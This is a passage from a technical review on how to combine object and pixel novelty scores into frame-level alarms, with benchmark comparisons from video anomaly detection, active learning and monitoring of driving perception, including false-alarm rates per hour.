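In the object version, MULDE uses Reiss and Hoshen's three kinds of features, and the highest object score becomes the frame score. In the whole-frame version, a video network turns each sequence of 16 complete frames into one feature vector, so no pooling is needed. Micorek and colleagues also made whole-frame versions of two other density methods, Reiss and Hoshen's method and MSMA, which measures how steeply the log-density changes. The table gives AUROC in percent on ShanghaiTech.

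| Density method | Highest object score | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| MULDE | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| MSMA | 84.1 | 76.7 |
| Reiss and Hoshen, Gaussian mixture for whole frames | 85.9 | 76.2 |

Scoring objects is better by 5 to 10 points, as one would expect when a single person behaves abnormally. But the two columns also use different features, so the gap does not measure the effect of pooling alone. These experiments also did not test averaging the object scores.

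UBnormal, a collection of computer-generated videos, gives the opposite result. Its abnormal events include fog and car accidents as well as fights. Whole-frame MULDE reaches 72.8%, 1.1 points more than the best object-based method in the comparison. That fits the theory of dense novelty, but the object-based method scores only human poses and cannot detect fog directly.

As with factory images, a high frame-level AUROC does not show that the maximum score came from the right object. Naji and colleagues therefore also use a measure that requires the flagged region to match the abnormal one. On ShanghaiTech, their method has a lower AUROC than an earlier system (77.1% vs. 82.4%) but scores higher on this measure (51.6% vs. 42.8%).

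All five of MULDE's benchmarks use fixed cameras. Reiss and Hoshen's strongest single score, velocity, depends on a fixed camera, because parked cars then have no optical flow. Everything at the roadside appears to move when the camera is on a moving vehicle.

### The average and the worst road user in accident videos

*Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares the average of the objects' scores with the maximum, using video from a moving camera. The network learns from ordinary driving to predict where each road user's box will be in the next frames, taking the camera vehicle's motion into account. Sudden changes in an accident should make these predictions fail.

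They score a road user in two ways. The first score is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and observed boxes, where the overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The second score measures how much the network's predictions for the current frame, made at several earlier moments, disagree with each other. It is the largest of four standard deviations, those of the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. This score does not require an observed box in the current frame.

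The frame score is either the average of all road users' scores or the worst single score. The tests use A3D, a collection of 1,500 dashcam accident videos from East Asia, and 165 videos from Street Accidents, recorded in Taiwan. The table gives AUROC in percent, and one column excludes the A3D accidents that involve the camera vehicle, which are about 60% of the total.

| Object score | Pooling | A3D | A3D, camera vehicle not involved | Street Accidents |
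|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Average | 49.7 | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| Overlap | Worst | 48.4 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Disagreement | Average | 59.3 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| Disagreement | Worst | 60.1 | 59.8 | 55.6 |

The average scores higher in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 1.3 points. Changing the object score on A3D matters much more, adding about 10 points with either rule. Every AUROC is close to the 50% expected by chance, so these results are weak evidence for either rule.

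Yao and colleagues explain that a failed prediction for one normal road user can determine the worst score, and that such failures are more common in videos with many objects. This is the crowding problem expected from probability theory when taking the maximum. Yao and colleagues do not report results by object count, so their explanation is untested. It fits the smaller gap between the two rules when the rules use disagreement, which is less sensitive to detection and tracking failures. In one of their examples, a familiar car at the left edge of the frame, partly hidden by trees, causes false alarms.

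With the disagreement score, using the highest score of any road user works better than averaging on the full collection, but averaging works better once accidents involving the camera vehicle are left out. These results do not support the idea that averaging helps most when the camera vehicle is hit, even though the impact disturbs the predictions for everyone in view.

A year later, the group used the average again on a larger collection, DoTA. *When, Where, and What?* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces its 4,677 accident videos and reports tests on 1,305 of them. The averaged disagreement score reaches an AUROC of 69.2%. A network that predicts the entire next frame and averages its error over all pixels reaches 67.5%. Restricting that network to detected road users lowers its AUROC to 64.8%.

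The restriction helps when the measure accounts for where the scores are high, though it looks harmful otherwise. *When, Where, and What?* introduces a stricter measure that weights each correctly flagged frame by the share of its total score inside the accident region. On this measure, the restriction raises the result from 24.4% to 42.1%. Averaging over the frame had hidden the unrestricted network's high scores on trees and other background.

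The accident regions in DoTA cover 11% of the frame on average, about a hundred times the share covered by the average obstacle in SegmentMeIfYouCan. Averaging scores could therefore work on DoTA and still fail on a small obstacle such as a crate.

### Choosing images to label

More comparisons of pooling rules come from active learning, the selection of images for people to label. The pooled scores are a detector's uncertainties about the objects in each image. The aim differs from an alarm's, since an image with many objects also provides many training examples.

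Brust, Käding and Denzler (2018), in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection*, train a detector on 17 of the 20 classes in PASCAL-VOC and then let it choose images of the other three. An object's score is $(1-(p_1-p_2))^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its two highest class probabilities. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.81, while 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.09. When the object scores in each image are summed, an image with ten fairly clear objects at 0.09 each outranks an image with one very uncertain object at 0.81.

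The table gives the detector's mean average precision (in percent) on the three new classes after training on different numbers of selected images. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Selection | 50 images | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.7 | 12.4 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Average | 9.0 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Maximum | 9.2 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 22.6 |
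| Sum | 8.5 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.7 |

The sum ranks last at first, leads clearly at 100 and 150 images, and has no advantage by 250. Brust and colleagues attribute its lead to the fact that it gives higher scores to images with many objects. Most PASCAL-VOC images show only one object, but each of the seven images that the sum ranked highest shows at least three. The average and the maximum perform alike because they are equal when an image has a single detection.

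This comparison counts only images, although people have to draw a box around every object in them. *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) counts both images and boxes. It scores each image by summing the entropy of the class probabilities over all detections. The next table shows how much less data the detector YOLOv3 needs with this selection than with random selection to reach 90% of its best accuracy. It also gives the number of boxes per selected image, calculated from the paper's totals.

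| Images | Fewer images | Fewer boxes | Boxes per image, random | Boxes per image, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters pasted onto photographs | 33% | 13% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| PASCAL-VOC | 23% | 12% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| BDD100K | 8% | 5% | 19.8 | 20.5 |

The sum favours crowded images, and part of its apparent advantage disappears when labelling effort is measured in boxes. On the driving images, however, the selected frames contain only about 4% more boxes than random ones. One possible reason is that YOLOv3 performs poorly on these images, reaching a mean average precision of only 42.6% even after training on all the data. Many of the boxes that people draw may be around small objects that the detector missed, which add nothing to the sum.

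Riedlinger and colleagues also warn that the average depends heavily on the detection confidence threshold. In the earlier frame C, 20 known objects each score 1 and a novel one scores 10, so the mean is 1.43. If a lower threshold admits 30 more boxes that each score 1, the mean falls to 1.18 for the same scene. The maximum stays at 10 unless one of the new boxes scores higher.

Later studies disagree on how to pool the scores. *Uncertainty Aware Active Learning for Reconfiguration of Pre-trained Deep Object-Detection Networks* (2023) uses the maximum, based on earlier results, but acknowledges that it is sensitive to outliers. *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (2026) describes summed entropy as a very common choice. In *Distance to Class Prototypes* (2026), routine objects dilute the score of a single informative one, so the method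 tends to select images that are difficult throughout. An alarm that pooled scores this way would miss a crate among familiar cars.

*Generative Verification* (2026) limits the effect of crowding by adding the scores of at most three detections per image, chosen by highest confidence rather than highest uncertainty. In a street with 20 objects, this rule would exclude an unfamiliar object detected with low confidence. A top-k mean of novelty scores avoids this because it selects objects by novelty, which the alarm is meant to detect.

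### Objects without a box

Pooling object scores cannot reveal a crate that has no box, so a frame with such a crate triggers the alarm only as often as an ordinary one. Let $d$ be the share of novel objects that get a box, $r$ the share of frames with a boxed novel object that trigger the alarm, and $\alpha$ the per-frame false-alarm rate. The overall detection rate is

$$d\,r+(1-d)\,\alpha$$

In the Gaussian example with 20 objects, the maximum detected 76% of novel objects at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If only 60% of novel objects get a box, the detection rate falls to 46%. Even with a perfect score and pooling rule, it could not exceed 60.4%.

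Frames without detections need a separate rule, because the average or maximum of no scores is undefined. Brust and colleagues gave such images a score of zero under all three pooling rules. Some of their images of birds, cows and sheep, the classes missing from the first round of training, produced no detections and so ranked last. The objects in these images tended to be hard even for people to recognise. In an alarm, the same rule would give the lowest possible novelty score to a frame with an undetected crate on an otherwise empty road.

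Published results can hide this problem. For one benchmark, Morais and colleagues removed frames in which their system could not detect or track the main subject. DoTA notes that detectors typically miss obstacles such as traffic cones. Its results by accident type omit collisions between the camera vehicle and an obstacle, such as dropped cargo, because no other road user behaves abnormally in them.

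Lowering the detector's confidence threshold produces more boxes, but also more false ones. Naji and colleagues lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5 for a benchmark with low-resolution video and then had to remove very small false boxes by discarding any under 300 pixels. That limit is 0.35% of the frame, more than three times the share that the average SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle covers. The same relative limit in road images would remove most of the small obstacles that the lower threshold is meant to recover.

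Tracking helps only with objects that the detector has already found. When a detected road user disappears behind another, Yao and colleagues' 2019 system keeps predicting its position for a limited time, but the system needs an earlier box to predict from.

*Distance to Class Prototypes* notes that a detected object of an unknown class still gets a low score if the detector confidently assigns it to a known class and its features are close to those of typical examples.

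The rest of the image can also provide evidence. *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023) notes that methods based on predicted object positions have difficulty when the camera vehicle goes out of control, and it adds a score for motion across the frame. In *When, Where, and What?*, averaging an object-based score with a frame-prediction score raises the AUROC from 69.7% to 73.0%. For collisions between another vehicle and an obstacle, the gain is smaller, from 63.8% to 65.2%. This combination used the restricted frame-prediction network, which ignores everything outside the detected road users, so neither score could account for an undetected traffic cone.

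## Tests on driving footage and the alarm rate on the road

If the detector draws no box around a traffic cone, the cone has no object score, but a per-pixel score map can still register it. Most novelty tests on road images therefore use pixel scores. These tests usually cover only which pixels or regions to flag, not whether to raise an alarm for the whole frame.

### Mahalanobis scores on four driving datasets

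Henriksson and colleagues tested whether they could use Mahalanobis scores to remove misclassified pixels from a segmentation. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and a small and a large version of DeepLab v3+. A pixel's score is the distance between its output and the typical outputs of its predicted class, which they estimated from correctly labelled training pixels. The test images came from Cityscapes, KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe), A2D2 (south-eastern Germany) and the American and Israeli parts of BDD100K.

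Rejecting every pixel beyond some distance ideally leaves fewer errors among the rest. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain. Risk is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. Henriksson and colleagues give an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage.

| Test images | Risk before rejection, large DeepLab | Coverage at 15% risk: PSPNet | Small DeepLab | Large DeepLab |
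|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 19% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 25% | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 31% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, USA | 43% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On new Cityscapes images, rejecting 1% or 2% of the pixels is enough, but on BDD100K almost no pixels are left at 15% risk. The large DeepLab network still has a risk of 28.6% on BDD100K after rejecting half of the pixels. Tightening the limit can also raise the risk, as it did for PSPNet on several datasets, because the score rejected correct pixels. Some of the differences between datasets have little to do with novel content, since A2D2 uses finer classes and some BDD100K cameras don't face forward.

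The study applies the requirement to entire datasets and never scores a frame as a whole. It sets the distance limits separately for each image, in 60 steps between that image's lowest and highest distance. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle could not set limits this way while driving, and they do so to show the score's best performance. Such limits also discard information that a frame alarm needs. If fog doubled every distance in a frame, the limits would double too, and each would keep the same pixels as before.

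If all frames used the same fixed limit, the share of rejected pixels could serve as a frame score, but an obstacle covering 0.10% of the frame could raise that score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

How well a fixed limit works also depends on how closely the road resembles the training roads. Chan and colleagues report the share of ordinary pixels that the Mahalanobis score flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel pixels. On German streets filmed with the same set-up as Cityscapes, the score flags 8.7%, the lowest share among ten methods. The share is 13.1% on their own road obstacle images and 87.0% on RoadAnomaly21, their collection of street images from around the world. They explain that a change of surroundings typically degrades methods based on Cityscapes statistics. On Indian streets, Angus and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score separated auto-rickshaws from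 cars less well than the network's highest class probability did.

### What obstacle sizes imply for a mean and a top-1% rule

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) has two parts. Static pastes objects into Cityscapes images, some with artificial fog, while Lost & Found uses real recordings of road hazards. Chan and colleagues measured the sizes of the novel regions in Lost & Found and several other collections. The table takes an average-sized region from each collection and applies the scores from the earlier frame A, 10 on the object and 1 elsewhere. The last row repeats frame B, which contains only ordinary clusters of high scores.

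| Images | Average novel region, share of frame | Mean | Top-1% mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 4.12% | 1.37 | 10 |
| BDD-Anomaly | 0.55% | 1.05 | 5.95 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 0.13% | 1.012 | 2.17 |
| Road obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan | 0.10% | 1.009 | 1.90 |
| LiDAR-guided Small Obstacle | 0.03% | 1.003 | 1.27 |
| Frame B, nothing novel | none | 1.15 | 4.0 |

A single object would have to cover 1.7% of the frame to outrank frame B under the mean, and 0.33% under the top-1% rule. An average region in the three road-hazard collections is too small to outrank it under either rule, even though each of its pixels scores ten times as high as the background. Both rules look better on RoadAnomaly21 because its animals and unknown vehicles can fill up to 40% of the image.

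The averages probably overstate the size of a typical obstacle. In SegmentMeIfYouCan's road images, obstacle size has a standard deviation of 0.25% of the frame, two and a half times the mean, so a few large obstacles must raise the average. The benchmark discards predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels, a limit that Chan and colleagues based on the smallest obstacles. A 50-pixel square is about 7 pixels wide, too small to fill even a 10 by 10 window.

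### Why pixel and region counts do not give a frame rate

Pixel results on these benchmarks have improved considerably. *OoDDINO* reports flagging only 0.06% of ordinary pixels on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where an earlier method flagged 2.52%. At Cityscapes resolution, 0.06% is still an average of about 1,000 falsely flagged pixels per frame, and the rate does not show how many frames contain them. Angus and colleagues likewise sum their pixel counts over all images before calculating rates.

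Pixel measures also fail to evaluate small anomalies properly, according to *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024). Component-level measures address this by counting connected regions of flagged pixels, so a small obstacle counts as much as a large one. In the most lenient version used by Chan and colleagues, an obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged regions exceeds 25%, and a flagged region counts as false if 25% or less of it lies on an obstacle.

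By this count, the best method on the 327 road-obstacle images finds 252 of 388 obstacles and produces 151 false regions. The Mahalanobis score finds 95 obstacles and produces 1,101 false regions, or 3.4 per image. The best method's 151 false regions could be spread across 151 images (46% of the set) or concentrated in ten (3%).

Because of several other choices in the benchmark's design, these counts don't measure how an alarm would perform. The benchmark has no separate set of obstacle-free frames for measuring false alarms. It excludes everything outside the road, about 61% of the image, so a false region on a tree or a pedestrian doesn't count against a method. It also sets each method's threshold using the test labels, which a vehicle does not have.

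A per-frame measure could resemble one used in research on aircraft landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitor a network for finding the runway in each camera image. They count an image as dangerous if the network makes any error on it and as safe otherwise. Their availability cost is the share of safe images that the monitor rejects.

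### Scoring whole frames without pooling

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) measure errors per frame without pooling scores. A large pretrained image network turns the entire frame into one feature vector, and a density model fitted to Cityscapes training frames scores how unusual that vector is. Their most successful density model is a normalizing flow, a network that learns to transform the features into a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to calculate.

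The tests treat known frames as positive, so the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary Cityscapes frames and raises a false alarm on the other 5%. The table gives the share of novel frames missed at that threshold, for features from two pretrained networks.

| Novel frames | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, real obstacles | 16% | 37% |
| Cityscapes with artificial objects added | 2% | 43% |
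| SegmentMeIfYouCan, road obstacles | 0% | 0% |
| Cityscapes with light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Cityscapes with dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% |

Neither network misses any SegmentMeIfYouCan frames, although obstacles cover only 0.12% of the pixels there. Obstacles cover the same share of the Lost and Found test images, but the networks miss 16% and 37% of those, so obstacle size cannot explain the difference. The Lost and Found camera set-up matches Cityscapes, whereas the SegmentMeIfYouCan frames include unfamiliar road surfaces, snow and night scenes. The density model may be responding to these and hardly to the obstacles. Testing obstacle-free frames from the same roads would show whether it is, but all ordinary frames in this test come from Cityscapes.

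The frames with artificial objects are a better control because the rest of each image is unchanged. Grounding DINO does very well on them and CLIP does not, though traces of the image editing could have helped either network.

Scores such as entropy, computed from a segmentation network's outputs, reach an AUROC of only 50% to 60% on Lost and Found, compared with 95% for Grounding DINO. The comparison does not include other ways of pooling the output scores, so a better pooling rule might narrow the gap.

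No published study appears to compare pooling rules for Mahalanobis scores on road frames. Henriksson and colleagues report results only for pixels, and PLUM's results on BDD100K are only for boxes. The closest comparison is the test in *Better than Average* that moves from video-game streets to Cityscapes, but it pools output uncertainty rather than Mahalanobis scores, and its novel frames differ from the ordinary ones across the whole image.

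### From frames to hours

A camera running at 10 frames per second delivers 36,000 frames an hour. A per-frame false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, and the 5% rate used by Keser and colleagues produces 1,800. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of about 0.003%.

At a rate this strict, the threshold for the maximum in the Gaussian example with 20 objects would rise from 3.29 to 4.69. The chance of detecting an object shifted by 4 in any one frame would fall from 76% to 25%. Reehorst and Schniter's calibration method would need about 83,000 independent ordinary frames instead of 230.

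Detection rates are also low in practice when the false-positive rate must be kept low. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) argues that a fleet can process only a limited number of false alarms. Its best detector finds 54% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 5% but only 27% at 1%.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) report a true per-frame false-alarm rate on real roads, although their monitor predicts detection failures instead of novelty. The detector it monitors finds road users in laser-scanner data. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle. Of the 6,019 test frames from the driving dataset nuScenes, 918 are failures.

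TRIM summarises each channel of the detector's internal features by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then combines the results of these pooling rules over successive frames. The table shows TRIM's strongest version, which uses four frames. The last column converts the rates to ordinary frames flagged per hour, based on the two annotated frames per second in nuScenes.

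| Share of failures caught | False-alarm rate | Falsely flagged frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 1,460 |
| 80% | 0.502 | 3,060 |
| 90% | 0.642 | 3,920 |
| 95% | 0.759 | 4,630 |

Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor should supplement other evidence, not trigger an alarm by itself. One of their simpler baselines pools by taking a maximum. It treats a frame as risky if the detector's highest confidence in it is low, and its AUROC is 43.6%, worse than chance. They suggest that frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence. Crowding thus makes this baseline miss risky frames, whereas it would cause false alarms if the maximum were taken over novelty scores.

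Alarm rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) tested a detector on photographs of people degraded in 17 ways, including blur, noise and fog. With the detector unchanged, the confidence threshold that best balanced misses and false detections was about 0.27 for clean images and 0.05 for coarsely pixelated ones. They also trained a monitor that estimates the detector's current behavior from a single image, and used it to adjust the threshold. A novelty alarm with a threshold set in clear weather could likewise give a very different number of alarms per hour in rain.

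### Persistence rules and correlated frames

A persistence rule sounds the alarm only after several suspicious frames, such as three in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would nearly eliminate false alarms. At 10 frames per second and a per-frame false alarm rate of 1%, a run of three would begin about once every 28 hours.

Successive frames are far from independent, because they show the same objects under the same light. Suppose 1% of ordinary frames are still flagged, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 flagged frames per hour then form about 36 runs, averaging ten frames each. Requiring three flagged frames in a row removes only the shortest runs and leaves 29 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require 35 flagged frames in a row, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 50 metres.

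*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes an error of this kind. Glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row who was clearly visible before and after. The monitor detected the error because it had been tracking the pedestrian and registered the disappearance. Waiting for a third or fourth suspicious frame before raising an alarm would not have filtered out a false alarm that lasted as long.

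Correlation between frames also limits the benefit of averaging scores over time. Averaging ten independent frames lowers the standard deviation of the score by 68% compared with a single frame. If the correlation is 0.9 between frames one apart, 0.81 between frames two apart, and so on, averaging ten frames lowers it by only 15%.

This fits the small gains that Yatbaz and colleagues found from longer windows. They tested window length on a version that uses features from three layers of the detector, which is not the strongest version. The false-alarm rate at 95% recall was 0.826 with one frame, 0.827 with four, and 0.774 with eight. The frames are half a second apart, so the eight-frame window covers 3.5 seconds. At 10 frames per second, eight frames would cover less than one second and probably help even less.

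Flagged frames come in runs, so counting events rather than frames gives a better idea of what a driver or remote operator would experience. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* for a monitor that predicts whether the vehicle's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. They merge consecutive alarms into one event and count it as false if no dangerous frame occurs during it or in the three seconds after it.

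With one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detects between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detects 71% to 84%. They note that they cannot measure a rate of one false alarm per hour, because the test set contains only 50 minutes of driving. If false alarms occur independently, it takes about three hours of driving without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour. The test in *Taming Silent Failures* has a similar limit. Its monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but by the study's calculation the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

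A sequential test is an alternative to a fixed number of frames. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence step by step and limits the probability of any false alarm during an episode. With one-hour episodes and a 1% limit, at most one hour in 100 would contain a false alarm on average. The method checks whether a learned safety condition still holds, and its experiments do not include driving perception. Using it for novelty would require a model of ordinary driving that accounts for the correlation between frames.

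### Weights for position, distance and risk

Area weighting gives a small obstacle almost no influence, however dangerous it is. Other weights could reflect where an object is and what it might do. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. One network predicts the next camera frame, and another labels each pixel. The frame score adds up the squared prediction errors $e_i^2$ over the set $R$ of pixels that belong to moving classes, such as people and cars:

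$$f=\sum_{i\in R} e_i^2\left(1-\frac{h_i}{H-1}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and $H$ is the number of rows. The bottom row has a weight of 1 and the top row a weight of 0, on the assumption that things lower in the image are closer.

The weight changes slowly with distance. For a camera 1.2 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 2,200 pixels, 1,024 rows and the horizon halfway up the image, the road surface has a weight of 0.63 at 20 metres and 0.56 at 40 metres. An object's area in the image shrinks to a quarter between those distances, so the sum still depends mainly on area. The restriction to moving classes also gives a crate no weight if the network labels it as road.

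Bolte and colleagues rescale the sum to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values in the video, so one extreme moment reduces all other scores. They had no labelled corner cases for measuring error rates. In their example video, the score is highest when a pedestrian suddenly crosses the road on a bend.

Later studies weight objects more precisely, but to evaluate detectors rather than to pool novelty scores. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights an object by its current distance, the closest distance it would reach and the time until then. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) uses the inverse of the distance. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), a missed vehicle counts more if it is close or fast, while a standard detection score hardly changes.

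Xiong and colleagues come closest to pooling by risk. Their best monitor calculates a score for each road user from its predicted path relative to the vehicle's own, and adds the highest of these scores to an estimate for the whole scene. For one planner, including the highest score raised average precision by 8.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.1). Like StructCore, the monitor combines a maximum with a term for everything else. However, it is trained on examples of dangerous plans, and no comparable training set exists for unanticipated objects.

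Multiplying novelty scores by such weights would also amplify the scores of ordinary objects nearby. With inverse distance, a familiar pedestrian who scores 3 at 5 metres gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a crate that scores 10 at 20 metres. Weighting the permitted error instead of the scores avoids this. The Bonferroni correction remains valid with unequal error levels for different objects, as long as the levels add up to $\alpha$ and do not depend on the novelty scores.

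If one of 20 objects lies in the vehicle's path and gets ten times the error level of each of the others, its level is 0.34% and the others get 0.034% each, for a 1% false-alarm rate per frame. In the Gaussian example, the threshold for the object in the path falls from 3.29 to 2.70, and the detection rate for a novel object there rises from 76% to 90%. The detection rate for a novel object elsewhere falls to 73%.
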